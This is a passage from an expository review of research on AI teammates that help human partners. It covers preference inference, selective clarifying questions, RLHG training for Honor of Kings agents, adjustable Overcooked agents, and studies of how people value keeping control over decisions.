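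Zhao and colleagues tested robots in a tidying task. One robot assumed that people would deliberately teach it what they wanted, and it did best with a simulated person who did so. The researchers' own two robots assumed that people would expect the robot to do its part, and they did best with people who did. In the final round of a pilot with five real people, teams with those two robots earned 86% and 72% of the best possible reward, compared with 48% for teams with the robot that expected teaching. Five people are too few to show which assumption is more realistic, but the gap suggests that the wrong assumption can make a team do much worse.

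Partners' preferences can also change during a session. In the SpotMe experiment, *Controlling Proactive Multimodal AI* reports that people's reactions to unprompted help depended on where they were in their own reasoning. One felt "pressure" when SpotMe responded before they had finished forming a thought, while another wanted it to think further ahead, to the "next step to the next step." Most participants still thought SpotMe generally stepped in at appropriate moments, so good timing is possible even when preferences shift. But a teammate that settles on one θ for each person will miss these changes.

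The original assistance game assumes that θ never changes. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) let it change every round. They prove that a human and an assistant who both follow suitable learning algorithms will, in the long run, earn at least about 63% of what the best fixed pair of strategies would have earned. No efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share, assuming a widely believed conjecture about the limits of computation.

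That guarantee applies only if the sequence of wishes is fixed before play begins. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues show that if wishes can depend on earlier rounds, there are fundamental limits to what an assistant can learn. Real partners' wishes surely do depend on earlier rounds. Someone whose teammate has just finished two puzzles uninvited may want it to leave the third alone, and a teammate that teaches changes what its partner needs help with. The theory also assumes that the assistant sees the reward after every round, but players rarely stop to report how satisfied they are.

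One simple precaution is to give evidence less weight as it ages. Suppose the partner's mood has a one-in-five chance of resetting between puzzles. By the next puzzle, the 0.63 from the refused hint becomes 0.8 × 0.63 + 0.2 × 0.3, or about 0.57. It falls below one third only after 11 puzzles without new evidence, so the refusal affects the teammate's estimate for a while but not permanently.

Some researchers don't try to infer what a partner wants. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024), for instance, trains an assistant to increase the influence of the human's actions.

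### Watching, asking and letting the partner choose

A teammate can watch what its partner does, ask what they want, or follow a setting they have chosen. Asking can be unreliable, because people don't always know what makes them want help. Lai, Buçinca and colleagues (2026), in *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance*, showed 50 people pairs of emails and asked which they would rather have an AI draft. Afterward, participants ranked urgency as the most important factor in their decisions, but it had almost no effect on what they chose. They mostly chose the email that would take more effort to write.

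The researchers tried to predict the choices with simple rules. A rule based on the factors people said mattered was right 57.7% of the time, a rule that weighted all the factors equally 58.9%, and a rule based on people's behavior 61.3%. The behavior-based rule was only slightly better than the others, and always guessing the more common answer would have been right 55.2% of the time. The emails were also hypothetical, and the study asked about reasons for wanting help in general. People may be wrong about why they want an email drafted and still know that they want to solve a puzzle themselves.

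Watching also doesn't interrupt the partner. *Deep Personalization* (2026) describes a desktop assistant that watches how somebody works and has a language model summarize what they are trying to do and when they like help. One type of user is "learning-oriented" and prefers guidance and explanation to a silent takeover. The model is instructed not to mistake a recurring task for a preference, which is sensible because someone who writes a report by hand every week may only be waiting for someone to offer help. Because the summaries are in ordinary language, a user could in principle read and correct them, which is hardly possible with the numbers inside a neural network.

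Asking works better when the teammate is selective about it. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) presents REVOIR, a method that uses the same kind of calculation as the one about offering a hint. An assistant using REVOIR estimates how well it could act after each answer the user might give, then subtracts a penalty for asking. It asks only if the result is higher than the value of acting immediately. In the puzzle example, a direct question with an honest answer would be worth 3.6 points, because the teammate could then always choose the better action.

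The researchers tested REVOIR on simulated cooking tasks in which the user had unstated preferences, such as non-dairy milk or having drinks served first. It satisfied 56% to 59% of the preferences when it had examples of other users to learn from, and about 50% without them. A rival system that earlier researchers had trained specifically to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions as REVOIR. In a separate question-answering task, REVOIR asked fewer questions when users could correct a mistake afterward. Language models without REVOIR tended to ask fewer questions when they reasoned more, whether or not a question would have been useful.

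When a preference is about process, correcting a teammate afterward is a poor substitute for being asked first. A user who gets a wrong answer can ask for another, but a player who has seen the solution to a puzzle can't forget it. A teammate that expects its mistakes to be easy to correct would solve the puzzle without asking. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also tested REVOIR only with simulated users, and the cooking tasks assume that the user leaves all the physical work to the agent, so a user could have a preference about the milk but not about who makes the omelet.

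Questions and offers can be annoying even when their content is good. *Oops, Not Now* (2026) reports on ten people who tried PEARL, an AI helper inside a game. Four complained that it interrupted, though few objected to what it told them, and several liked the explanations they had asked for. One said it "was telling me the answer before I asked it." This suggests that a teammate should wait for a natural pause and ask whether the player wants a hint before giving one.

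In *Propose to Learn, Learn to Propose* (2026), the assistant proposes possible next steps and learns what the human wants from whether they accept or reject them. The human stays in control throughout. This approach suits jobs such as designing a building, where a bad suggestion does little harm, but it is less suited to puzzles because a proposed move may give away what the player wanted to find.

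Some uncertainty will remain however well the teammate asks. *Vision* (2026) argues that an assistant should be able to recognize when a person has no single stable preference. A teammate might think there is a 50% chance that its partner wants to solve a given puzzle, either because it hasn't yet found out what the partner wants or because the partner wants to solve about half of all puzzles. One good question can settle the first case, but in the second the teammate has to ask each time or look for what the puzzles the partner chooses to solve have in common.

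Settings give partners the most direct control, and they suit people who already know which parts of a task they want to do themselves. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, the survey about everyday and work tasks, includes 2,156 written answers. Many people wanted the AI to do much of the work and leave the important decisions to them, and they rarely described a choice between doing everything themselves and handing everything over. One asked the AI to act "autonomously, but I want to approve and review major changes." People could express that preference by listing the decisions they want to keep, but not by setting a single slider for how much the AI does.

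Saved settings can go out of date, though. In *Supporting Allyship in Virtual Collaboration with Artificial Intelligence* (2026), participants considered an AI that arranges support for a disabled coworker. They wanted the coworker to decide in the moment whether to start getting help, rather than have the AI act automatically on a saved preference. *Smart Glasses for Ubiquitous Computing* (2026) also recommends letting people adjust an assistant's initiative during an activity, since someone may want detailed guidance while learning and only occasional reminders later. The paper warns against treating every dismissal as a permanent preference, or every accepted suggestion as proof that the help was useful.

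A teammate can combine the three methods by using a setting as its prior. Suppose a player ticks a box saying "let me solve the puzzles", so the teammate starts with a probability of 0.9 that they are hands-on. If the player accepts a hint, this drops to 0.69, and the teammate should still wait. Using the same numbers as before, the player would have to accept three hints in a row before the teammate finished the puzzle uninvited. If the player says "just do this one for me", the teammate should solve that puzzle at once but leave the box ticked for the next one.

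## Training a teammate to advance the player's own goals

A teammate that has worked out what its partner wants still has to learn how to help them get it. Gao and colleagues, whose agent left a monster to the player in *Honor of Kings*, developed a training method for this called Reinforcement Learning from Human Gain (RLHG). The method takes the player's goals as given and addresses how to reward an agent for something the player achieves.

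### A vote on what players want

In *Honor of Kings*, two teams of five players, each controlling one hero, fight along three lanes defended by turrets. A team wins by destroying the crystal in the other team's base. Monsters in the jungle between the lanes give resources to whoever kills them. A match lasts 10 to 20 minutes. The game also gives each player an MVP (most valuable player) score.

Gao and colleagues asked 30 experienced players what they try to achieve in the game. Each could vote for up to five goals, either from a list of eight or their own. A high MVP score got the most votes, ahead of victory. The next most popular goals were taking part in team fights, achieving highlights (killing two or more enemies in quick succession) and collecting resources.

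The vote shows that these players wanted things for themselves as well as a win. Someone who votes for both a high score and a win hasn't indicated which matters more, so the vote doesn't mean that players would rather have the high score.

The researchers turned the four goals other than victory into a human reward. For instance, the player earns 1 point for killing an enemy hero or assisting in a kill, loses 1 for dying, and earns 2 for a highlight and 1 for the power-up from certain monsters. The researchers chose these weights themselves, though the players' votes had determined the goals.

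### The agent that followed the player all match

The simplest approach is to add the human reward to the agent's own. The agent then tries to maximize

J = E[G + α·Gᴴ]

G is the agent's usual return, Gᴴ is the player's return (the discounted sum of human rewards), and E means the average over many matches. The weight α sets how much the player's goals count. Gao and colleagues set α to 2, so the agent should give up a point of its own reward whenever this brings the player more than half a point.

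The researchers started with Wukong, the agent trained to win, and trained it further on this sum. Its training partner was JueWu-SL, a model that learned from human play and is about as good as the top 1% of players. The resulting agent raised JueWu-SL's results on all four goals. But it followed its partner around for the whole match, and its teams won so rarely that the researchers left it out of their tests with people.

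Gao and colleagues blame a credit-assignment problem, in which training gave the agent credit for things it hadn't caused. Good players get plenty of kills without help. An agent standing nearby is also rewarded for those kills, so it may learn to stand nearby.

### Rewarding only improvement

RLHG estimates what the player would have achieved anyway and rewards the agent only for improving on that. Training has two stages.

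In the first stage, the researchers freeze Wukong so that it stops learning, and have it play many matches with the human model. They then train a neural network to predict the player's return from any situation s in those matches. This prediction, V₀(s), is the baseline.

In the second stage, they freeze the baseline and train the agent. The human gain from taking action a in situation s is

Δ(s, a) = E[Gᴴ | s, a] − V₀(s)

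which is the return the player can expect after that action, minus what the player could expect with Wukong. A second network learns the average of the positive gains in each situation. RLHG subtracts this average from the gain of each action, multiplies the result by α and adds it to the usual measure of how well the action served the agent's own reward. The agent then becomes more likely to repeat actions with a high total.

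Suppose a player is about to fight two enemies, and players in this situation go on to earn 4 points on average with Wukong. The table shows four actions the agent currently takes equally often. All the numbers are invented. The last two columns show how much credit each action gets for its effect on the player, before multiplying by α.

| Agent's action | Player's return | Gain | Credit if rewards are simply added | Credit under RLHG |
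|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shield the player | 7 | +3 | +2.5 | +1 |
| Draw one enemy away | 5 | +1 | +0.5 | −1 |
| Follow and do nothing | 4 | 0 | −0.5 | −2 |
| Go and take the player's monster | 2 | −2 | −2.5 | −4 |

The simple method compares each action's return with the average return, 4.5. RLHG compares each gain with the average positive gain, which is (3 + 1) / 2 = 2, so only the most helpful action gets positive credit.

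The two credit columns differ by exactly 1.5 in every row, even though this method looks stricter. In theory, subtracting the same amount from every action in a situation doesn't change what an agent learns on average, because only the differences between actions matter. The simple method also already cancels out any kill the player would get whatever the agent did. So, in theory, the baseline alone shouldn't turn an agent that follows the player uselessly into one that helps.

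A filter could explain how RLHG preserves the ability to win. In the conference version of the paper, Gao and colleagues ignore actions without a positive gain only when they train the network that learns the average. In another version, they also apply this filter when they update the agent. Following the player and taking the player's monster would then both get a credit of 0, and the agent would choose between them based on its own reward. An odd side effect is that drawing one enemy away, which helps a little, would get less credit than taking the monster.

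Without the filter, the difference must come from practical details, such as noisy estimates and limits on how far each update can change the agent. RLHG clearly did better than the simple method in simulated matches, but the reason is uncertain.

The baseline also depends on how Wukong behaves. Suppose a monster is worth 1 point to the player, and Wukong leaves it to them one time in five. The baseline then includes 0.2 points for that monster, and an agent that leaves it to the player produces a gain of 0.8. If Wukong had always left the monster alone, there would be no gain. RLHG can therefore teach an agent to hold back because Wukong, the agent it started from, so often took what the player wanted.

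Half of the agent's training matches have no human model in them, so that the agent keeps its ability to win. Because the agent can't see the human model's policy directly, it also has a memory network that summarizes how the player plays from their recent history. The second stage took 40 hours on 288 graphics processors and nearly 50,000 processor cores, so most researchers could not repeat it exactly.

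### Thirty players and 600 matches

Gao and colleagues then tested the agent with 15 people from the top 1% of players and 15 from the top 30%. Each person played 20 matches, with either four Wukong agents or four RLHG agents as teammates, and didn't know which. The opponents were always four Wukong agents and the human model. The researchers slowed the agents' reactions to about a third of a second to match those of strong human players.

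| Average result | Top 1%, with Wukong | Top 1%, with RLHG | Top 30%, with Wukong | Top 30%, with RLHG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matches won | 52% | 46.7% | 34% | 30% |
| MVP score | 8.86 | 10.28 | 7.44 | 9.10 |
| Highlights per match | 0.53 | 0.87 | 0.37 | 0.75 |
| Participation rate | 46% | 58% | 41% | 59% |
| Resources | 5.30 | 6.28 | 4.98 | 5.80 |
| Gaming experience (1 to 5) | 3.06 | 4.22 | 2.40 | 4.01 |
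| Overall preference (1 to 5) | 3.06 | 4.19 | 2.65 | 3.95 |

With RLHG teammates, the weaker group got a higher average MVP score than the top players did with Wukong, and about twice as many highlights as before. The increase in resources is less certain than the other increases because resources varied so much.

Both groups won fewer matches with RLHG, but chance could easily produce drops this small. Gao and colleagues don't state how many matches each person played with each agent. An even split would give 150 matches per agent in each group, and the reported percentages fit that number exactly. The top players would have won 78 matches with Wukong and 70 with RLHG, and the other players 51 and 45. If the two agents were equally good at winning, gaps at least this large would appear about 36% of the time for the top players, 46% for the others, and 24% for both groups combined.

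That doesn't show that the agent helped without lowering the win rate. If the matches are treated as independent, the combined results are compatible with anything from a fall of about 12 percentage points to a rise of about 3. Reliably detecting a fall of 5 points would take roughly 1,500 matches with each agent.

The simulations were large enough to do this, because each agent played 10,000 matches with the human model, which gives a margin of error of about 1 percentage point on its win rate. The researchers report that RLHG's win rate was slightly lower than Wukong's in the simulations too. They expected this, since an agent that works toward the player's goals has to give up some of its ability to win. A small drop in win rate therefore seems likely, but its size is less clear with real partners, who are mostly weaker than the human model.

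Players liked the RLHG agent much better than Wukong even though they won less often with it, so the pleasure of winning can't explain their preference. On the question about gaming experience, a 3 meant that playing with the agent was close to playing with human teammates. Top players rated Wukong about 3 and the others rated it lower, while both groups rated RLHG above 4. One top player said that the RLHG agent "frequently helps me do what I want to do."

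The instructions could have influenced the ratings in both directions. They told players to win as often as possible, and a win added $2 to the $5 they earned for each match. At the observed win rates, playing with RLHG cost a player about 9 cents a match, so the study is a weak test of what people would give up. The instructions also told players that their teammates would help them with their individual goals, which may have led them to judge the agents by that standard.

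A more serious problem is that RLHG was not only rewarded for the player's goals but also spent half of its extra training with a human model, while Wukong had trained only with other agents. Some of the improvement may therefore come from practice with a humanlike partner. There is a hint of this in the ratings, where the weaker group scored the reasonableness of the agent's behavior at 2.03 for Wukong and 3.60 for RLHG. As in Hanabi, people may have disliked Wukong partly because they found its behavior baffling. Separating the two explanations would require people to play with a version of Wukong trained with the human model on the agent's own reward alone.

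Practice with the wrong partners can make an agent less cooperative. *Designs for Enabling Collaboration in Human-Machine Teaming via Interactive and Explainable Systems* (2024) describes an *Overcooked* kitchen in which people like to pass ingredients across a central counter. When people tried this with an agent from earlier research, it froze for most of the game, and they had to settle for a worse strategy of working separately. Another well-known method trains agents with a varied group of partners, about a third of which act completely at random. The researchers suspect that this teaches an agent to make up for its partner by doing everything itself.

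### Going back to winning when the match is in danger

Gao and colleagues added a way to limit how much the team gives up for the player's goals. During a match, one of the agent's networks estimates the agent's future return, a rough measure of how well the team is doing. The method rescales this estimate and compares it with a threshold, ξ. The agent helps the player with their goals when the estimate is above ξ and plays to win when it is below. At ξ = 0 the agent always helps, and at ξ = 1 it never does.

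With ξ at 0.4, for example, an agent would leave a monster to the player if its team were comfortably ahead, with an estimate of 0.7. If the team then lost a big fight and the estimate dropped to 0.3, the agent might compete for the next monster. In simulated matches, raising ξ increased the win rate but reduced how much the human model achieved of its own goals.

The weight α controls the same trade-off, but it is fixed during training. Raising it improved the human model's results and lowered the win rate. When α was too high, the team lost so often that even the MVP score suffered, so a player who cares only about their own score still needs a teammate that can win. The threshold ξ is adjustable without retraining the agent, so a player could set it high for a ranked match and low for an evening with friends.

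Neither setting directly limits how many wins the team gives up. A designer willing to lower the team's win rate by up to two percentage points would have to simulate matches at several values of ξ and pick the lowest one that stays within that limit.

The threshold is also based on the assumption that the player's own goals matter least when the team is in trouble. For some players they matter most then, because the best moment of a match is turning it around themselves. But that is when this agent would start taking monsters again. The threshold should be very low for a player who would rather lose than watch the agent rescue the match, and high for one who mainly wants to win but enjoys the occasional highlight. The agent cannot find out for itself which kind of player it has.

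### More kills is still a score

RLHG trains one agent for everybody, using goals that were popular in a group. A player who likes to protect others, or who wants to practice a difficult hero without worrying about results, gets the same help as someone who wants kills. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't try to infer goals accurately, and suggest learning goals from human feedback when they are hard to measure.

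In *Constructing Hybrid-Driven Agents for MOBA through Player Modeling*, Yan and Zhang propose building *Honor of Kings* agents around player profiles, which would address part of this problem. Profiles are still far from capturing what one person wants in one match. Sheng and Paleja, whose *Overcooked* bot learned to steer whole teams, warn that such systems may pursue the task reward at the expense of users' preferences. They also warn that their own method doesn't guarantee a fit with individuals.

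The goals themselves are also mostly results. The game can count MVP score, highlights and resources at the end of a match, though for one player rather than the team. Participation comes closest to a preference about how to play, since it concerns being involved. The human reward doesn't represent a player's wish to choose the plan or to learn to win a fight without help.

The weights do not even consistently favor letting the player strike the final blow. Suppose the player and the agent have both been attacking the same enemy. Whichever of them finishes it off earns 1 point for the kill, and the other earns 1 for the assist, so their combined total is the same either way, apart from smaller items such as gold.

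This changes if the player has just killed somebody else, because a second kill counts as a highlight. The player then earns 3 points for the kill but only 1 for an assist. With α at 2, the agent gets 4 extra points for leaving the kill to the player, as much as it gets for destroying the enemy's base. This gives it a strong incentive to weaken enemies and line them up for the player. Someone who wants a spectacular record will enjoy that, but a striving player may find such kills rather hollow.

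The tests also gave each player four agents that all served that player. Most matches in a game like this involve several people, and they can't all have the highest score or get the same kill. Gao and colleagues leave helping several people at once to future work. Adding up everyone's rewards would favor whoever turns help into points most efficiently, which could leave a beginner without help.

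### Learning the reward from comparisons

Researchers can use preference-based reinforcement learning instead of writing the human reward by hand. A person watches two short clips of behavior and picks the better one. A network learns a reward that would explain the person's choices, and the agent trains on that reward. Researchers usually link rewards to choices with the Bradley-Terry model, which Mayer and colleagues used for choices between bots. Here each clip's total reward replaces a bot's utility. If a person prefers the first clip nine times out of ten, the network should learn to give it a total reward about 2.2 higher than the second clip's.

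This method can capture preferences that nobody thought to list. A researcher could show two clips in which the team delivers the same soup at the same moment, with the player carrying it in one and the agent carrying it in the other. Anyone who consistently prefers one clip has a process preference, since the results are identical.

*Incorporating Human Flexibility through Reward Preferences in Human-AI Teaming* (Bhambri, Verma and colleagues, 2023) extends the method from a single agent to a team of a human and an AI. In its assistance game, the agent learns the shared reward by asking the human for comparisons. This reward covers what both players do, so it can include preferences about how they divide the work.

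The clips have to show the human acting too. If the agent has no accurate model of how its partner plays, it has to make up the partner's actions. The person then sees their own character do things they would never do, which makes it hard to tell whether the agent played well.

Bhambri and colleagues measured this with simulated humans, in a highway driving task and in tasks where the human and the AI each control some of a robot's joints. Three existing algorithms all did best when the human stuck to one plan and the AI could see the human's actions throughout training. Performance fell when the human switched between three plans, and it fell much further when the AI had to fill in the human's actions with random ones. In one experiment, the AI saw the human's real actions only in the early part of training, and its performance collapsed as soon as it could no longer see them.

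A real person can't take part in millions of training steps, so a practical version would need a good human model, as RLHG does. Bhambri and colleagues also point out that a reward learned from one person may not suit another. Because the method learns a single reward for both the task and the person's preferences, it has no parameter like α or ξ to adjust later.

The researchers also had 20 people make soup with a helper agent, to test how hard it is to adapt to a partner. Six people adapted by picking up a bowl from the station where the helper passed things to them, and only two of them finished the soup. The ten who took a bowl from their own dispenser all finished. When people instead followed a fixed plan, everyone finished, taking an average of 46 seconds instead of 93. People also found this less frustrating. Following a fixed plan takes less thought with any partner, so the comparison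 doesn't show that an agent trained on preferences would help as much. But it supports the researchers' argument that most methods leave the human to do the adapting.

### Rewards for how the agent behaves

Another approach rewards a teammate for its own conduct, whatever the player achieves. Siu and colleagues hoped that the traits people liked in Hanabi bots could stand in for human feedback during training, since having people judge an agent throughout is rarely practical. For instance, a bot could lose points for discarding a playable card. But training could push a trait much further than it went in any bot people have rated. People gave the highest ratings to bots whose moves depended moderately on the previous move, so rewarding ever closer dependence would eventually make a bot less popular.

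In *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human-AI coordination* (2026), researchers added reward terms based on social norms to an agent that had to avoid collisions. Its interactions became more predictable during training. For a comparison agent without those terms, the outcome stayed uncertain and the probability of a collision remained around 15%. Almost any partner benefits from a predictable teammate, so predictability is safer to reward than kills, although a predictable agent can still take every monster.

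Rewards of this general kind have already been used in a commercial game. *Advancing DRL Agents in Commercial Fighting Games* describes Shūkai, an agent in *Naruto Mobile*, which has more than 100 million registered users. Its designers wanted the agent to be strong and to keep people playing over a long period. However, Shūkai plays a fighting game, so it is not evidence about teammates.

In *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025), the rewards for how to play go to simulated partners. The researchers defined nine preferences in three categories and trained 24 partners with different habits, one for each combination of encouraged and discouraged preferences within a category. As with hidden-utility self-play, practice with these partners doesn't give an agent a reason to value what they like.

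McDonald and Gonzalez (2025), in *Controllable Complementarity*, put the preferences into the teammate itself and let players set them. Their method, Behavior Shaping, trains a single *Overcooked* agent on the team's reward plus three adjustable terms:

r′ = R + ω₁·(agent delivers a dish) + ω₂·(agent puts an onion in a pot) + ω₃·(agent puts soup on a plate)

R is 1 whenever the team delivers a dish, whoever carries it. Before each training round, the computer draws the three weights at random and shows them to the agent. The agent learns to behave differently depending on the weights, so no one has to train a new agent for a partner with different preferences. With ω₁ at −1, a dish that the agent delivers is worth 1 − 1 = 0 to it, while a dish that its partner delivers is worth 1, so the agent has good reason to leave deliveries to its partner.

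In a first experiment with 59 people, the agent played with all its weights at zero. In four of the five kitchens, it still scored higher than an agent that had trained only with copies of itself, and people tended to prefer it. Training with random weights evidently gave it practice with many kinds of partner.

In a second experiment, 116 people could tell the agent to encourage, discourage or stay neutral about delivering dishes and about filling pots. They also played with an agent whose settings they could see but not change, and with one whose settings were hidden. At the same score, they rated the agent they controlled 1.39 points more enjoyable on a 21-step scale than the one with hidden settings, slightly more than the 1.23 points that one more delivered dish added. When the agent didn't seem to follow its settings, people minded more if they had chosen them.

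For their last round in each kitchen, players could choose any of the three agents, and most were likely to choose the one they could control. In three of the five kitchens, those who did tended to encourage one job and discourage the other, even though different settings scored as well or better and each dish earned them a bonus. McDonald and Gonzalez interpret this as a preference for a predictable partner. Players may equally have wanted to keep one job for themselves, since an agent that only fills pots leaves the deliveries to the player. Some may not have known which settings scored best after so few rounds.

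Behavior Shaping avoids RLHG's main weakness because each player decides what the agent should do. But its weights cover only the agent's own actions. A player who discourages the agent from making deliveries gets the chance to make them, but the agent earns no extra reward for clearing the player's path to the serving counter. RLHG would reward that help if deliveries were among the player's goals and the help led to more of them than a player would have made with the old agent.

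## Leaving decisions to the human

The players in McDonald and Gonzalez's experiment may have liked the agent they could control partly because people value making decisions for its own sake. If so, a teammate that decides for its partner deprives them of something they value, even when it decides better than they would.

### What people give up to stay in control

*The Control Premium* (Owens, Grossman and Fackler, 2014) measured how much money people give up to keep control of a payoff by betting on themselves rather than on a partner. According to a 2012 working paper version, participants first looked at each quiz question for 15 seconds and estimated the chance that they, or their partner, would answer it correctly. Later they chose between a bet that paid $20 if they answered one of their own questions correctly and a bet that paid $20 if their partner answered a different one correctly.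 Someone who gives themselves a 60% chance and their partner 65% loses $1 of an expected $13 by betting on themselves.

If participants had cared only about money, their own estimates would have led them to bet on themselves 56.4% of the time. They did so 64.9% of the time, and the average participant gave up 8% to 15% of their expected earnings to stay in control. Overconfidence can't easily explain this, because the comparison uses each person's own estimates. The effect also didn't clearly shrink when people learned more about how good their partner was. But participants differed widely. In the working paper, the most common amount people would pay for control was zero, just over a quarter would pay something, and some would pay to avoid having it.

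In *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2013) studied a situation closer to working with a teammate. One participant, the "principal", could run a project or hand it to another, the "agent". Whoever ran it chose between two versions and decided how much effort to put in. More effort raised the chance of success but cost that player money. The principal named the lowest effort from the agent at which they would hand the project over. At that level, the principal should find running the project and handing it over equally attractive.

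Each option is a lottery, with some chance of a high payoff and some chance of a low one. The researchers later asked the principals what each lottery was worth to them, without mentioning who had made the decisions behind it. If control had no value in itself, the two lotteries should have been worth the same. On average, the principals valued the lottery from handing the project over 16.7% more than the one from keeping it. If a principal's own project was worth 100 points, the agent's had to be worth about 117 before the principal would hand the project over. Of the 69 principals, 83% put a positive value on control and 16% a negative one.

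When the researchers doubled all the payoffs, the value people placed on control roughly doubled too, so people were not just paying a small fixed amount for the pleasure of choosing. People also valued control more when the agent's interests were closer to the principal's. This suggests that people want control even when they have little reason to fear what the other side will choose, which matters for AI teammates because they are supposed to share their partner's goal.

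However, the other player in both experiments was a person. Handing over a project also put the principal in a subordinate position, and Bartling and colleagues could not separate the pleasure of deciding from the displeasure of having someone else decide. That displeasure might be weaker or stronger when a program makes the decision.

### Steering a robot arm

Robotics offers evidence about machines. Robot arms that help people with disabilities often use shared autonomy, which blends the person's command with the robot's:

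output = α × robot's command + (1 − α) × person's command

In *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy*, Collier, Narayan and Admoni (2025) had 24 people use a joystick to guide a robot arm toward objects. They varied α, the robot's share of the steering. At α = 0 the person steers alone, and at α = 1 the robot does. The arm moved only while the person was using the joystick, and α affected only its direction. With a higher α, people performed better but had a weaker sense of agency, the feeling that their own actions control what happens.

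Collier and colleagues also describe an earlier study in which people with spinal cord injuries compared steering a robotic arm themselves with letting it work autonomously. The autonomous arm took significantly less effort, but after three weeks people were on average more satisfied with steering. In *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming* (2017), participants likewise tended to prefer direct control to autonomy, although direct control did worse on every objective measure.

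The 2017 paper suggests that people may penalize a robot for its shortcomings more than they penalize themselves for their own. If that is the whole explanation, people would accept a robot that never missed the cup, and their preference would be about outcomes. The money experiments make that less likely, but they don't show how much it explains people's preferences about robot arms. People also differ in their preferences and impairments, which *Is More Autonomy Always Better?*, by Bhattacharjee, Gordon and colleagues, names among the reasons it is hard to build an autonomous robot that feeds people.

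### Workers who let the robot decide

The main evidence on the other side comes from *Decision-Making Authority, Team Efficiency and Human Worker Satisfaction in Mixed Human-Robot Teams* (Gombolay, Gutierrez and colleagues, 2015). In the study, 24 people assembled a Lego model with a robot and a human assistant in a laboratory set up like a small factory. The team had to fetch and build eight kits of parts, finishing each kit within ten minutes of starting to fetch it. The robot could only fetch, and two workers could not use the same station at once.

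Each participant worked under three arrangements. In one, the participant assigned all the tasks; in another, they picked their own tasks and the robot assigned the rest; and in the third, the robot assigned everything. The robot always used a scheduling program to decide the order of the tasks.

| Who assigned the tasks | Average planning time | Average assembly time |
|---|---|---|
| The participant | 315 seconds | 582 seconds |
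| The participant for themselves, the robot for the others | 108 seconds | 564 seconds |
| The robot | 30 seconds | 520 seconds |

In Gombolay and colleagues' study, people were most willing to work with the robot again when it assigned all the tasks, and they also rated the team's work highest under that arrangement. The researchers had expected people to like the shared arrangement best. But one participant wrote that "there is something soul-sucking about taking the thinking away from the workers."

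The researchers recommend giving robots as much autonomy as possible in coordinating a team. One 90-minute session is not enough to support that, especially since the participants were students and young professionals whose jobs the robot did not threaten. But the result is a counterexample to the idea that people always want to decide.

### Which decisions people want to keep

These experiments differ in how much work the decision took. In the quiz experiment, people only had to pick one of two bets. Gombolay's participants had to divide 16 subtasks among three workers of different speeds and write out the assignments on blank paper, which one called "a headache for me". The whole job took almost six minutes longer when the participant assigned everything than when the robot did, and nearly five of those minutes were spent planning. People may have been glad to let the robot decide because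 it spared them this work, not because they wanted to give up authority.

After handing over decisions about who did which task, participants still fetched parts and built the model. They all wanted the same finished model, so who fetched which kit affected little that they cared about. By contrast, someone who gives up steering a robot arm has almost nothing left to do.

Some decisions also feel more central than others. *Fitts' List Revisited* (2025) describes an experiment in which a person and a robot shared a physical task that involved deciding where a tool went and how hard it pressed. People felt they lost much more autonomy when the robot took over the position than when it took over the force. The researchers suggest that whoever controls the position directs the work, while the other partner only adjusts their effort in response.

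People's sense of agency also depends on who decides in their place. Yang, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *Preserving Sense of Agency*, asked 21 people to imagine four household robots and rate how much agency they would feel with each, on a five-point scale. Their statistical model implies that, compared with steering the robot directly, people feel about 0.9 points less agency when the robot acts alone after learning from their demonstrations, 1.9 points less when it acts alone on the manufacturer's program, and 2.0 points less when a professional operates it remotely. So people can feel in charge of a robot that does all the work, as long as they decide how it works. However, the robot that learned from demonstrations also let them take over with a controller, which may account for some of its advantage.

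Participants in that survey wanted more control when a mistake could do serious harm, such as when the robot was making a snack for a child with allergies. This preference is partly about the outcome, and it might weaken if the robot had a long record of making safe snacks.

These results suggest that people readily give up a decision if making it is tedious and they don't much care which way it goes, but keep decisions that set the direction of the work or carry serious risks. No single experiment has varied all of these factors, so this is only a plausible reading of quite different studies. It fits the written answers in Wheeler and colleagues' survey, where many people wanted to keep the important decisions.

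### Measuring a person's influence in bits

To leave the important decisions to its partner, a teammate has to recognize them. Some researchers use empowerment, a measure of how much a person's actions influence what happens next. It is the mutual information between the person's action A and the later state S, or how much knowing the action reduces uncertainty about the state:

I(A; S) = H(S) − H(S | A)

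H is entropy, the usual measure of uncertainty, and one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin flip. H(S | A) is the uncertainty about S that remains once the action A is known.

Suppose someone in a hallway is equally likely to choose the left or the right door, and each leads to a different room. Before they choose, there is one bit of uncertainty about where they will end up. Afterward there is none, so their empowerment is 1 − 0 = 1 bit. If the doors stick, so that one time in ten the person ends up in the other room, 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain after the choice and empowerment falls to 0.53 bits.

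If a teammate locks the right door, the person ends up in the left room whatever they try, and their empowerment is 0. It is also 0 if the teammate always carries them to the left room, even if they wanted to go there. Empowerment measures only the person's influence over what happens, so a teammate can try to increase it without knowing what the person wants.

Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced empowerment in 2005 and defined it as the largest mutual information that any way of choosing actions could produce. By this definition, someone who always takes the left door still has 1 bit, because they could have gone right. Later work often uses *effective* empowerment, which depends on how the person actually behaves. This person's effective empowerment is 0 bits, because their choice was predictable.

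*AvE* (2020), by Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, applied the idea to assistance. Their method, Assistance via Empowerment, adds the human's empowerment to an assistant's reward. The assistant only tries to make sure that the human's actions can achieve a lot, rather than inferring the human's goal as in an assistance game. It therefore removes obstacles but leaves the human to reach the goal. The researchers believe they were the first to use empowerment successfully with real people in this kind of setting. Their method does not outperform an assistant that already knows the goal, and they recommend it particularly when goals are hard to infer.

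*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* then used effective empowerment, which is easier to estimate in complicated environments, but tested it only with simulated humans.

### A coding assistant that stops at the uncertain part

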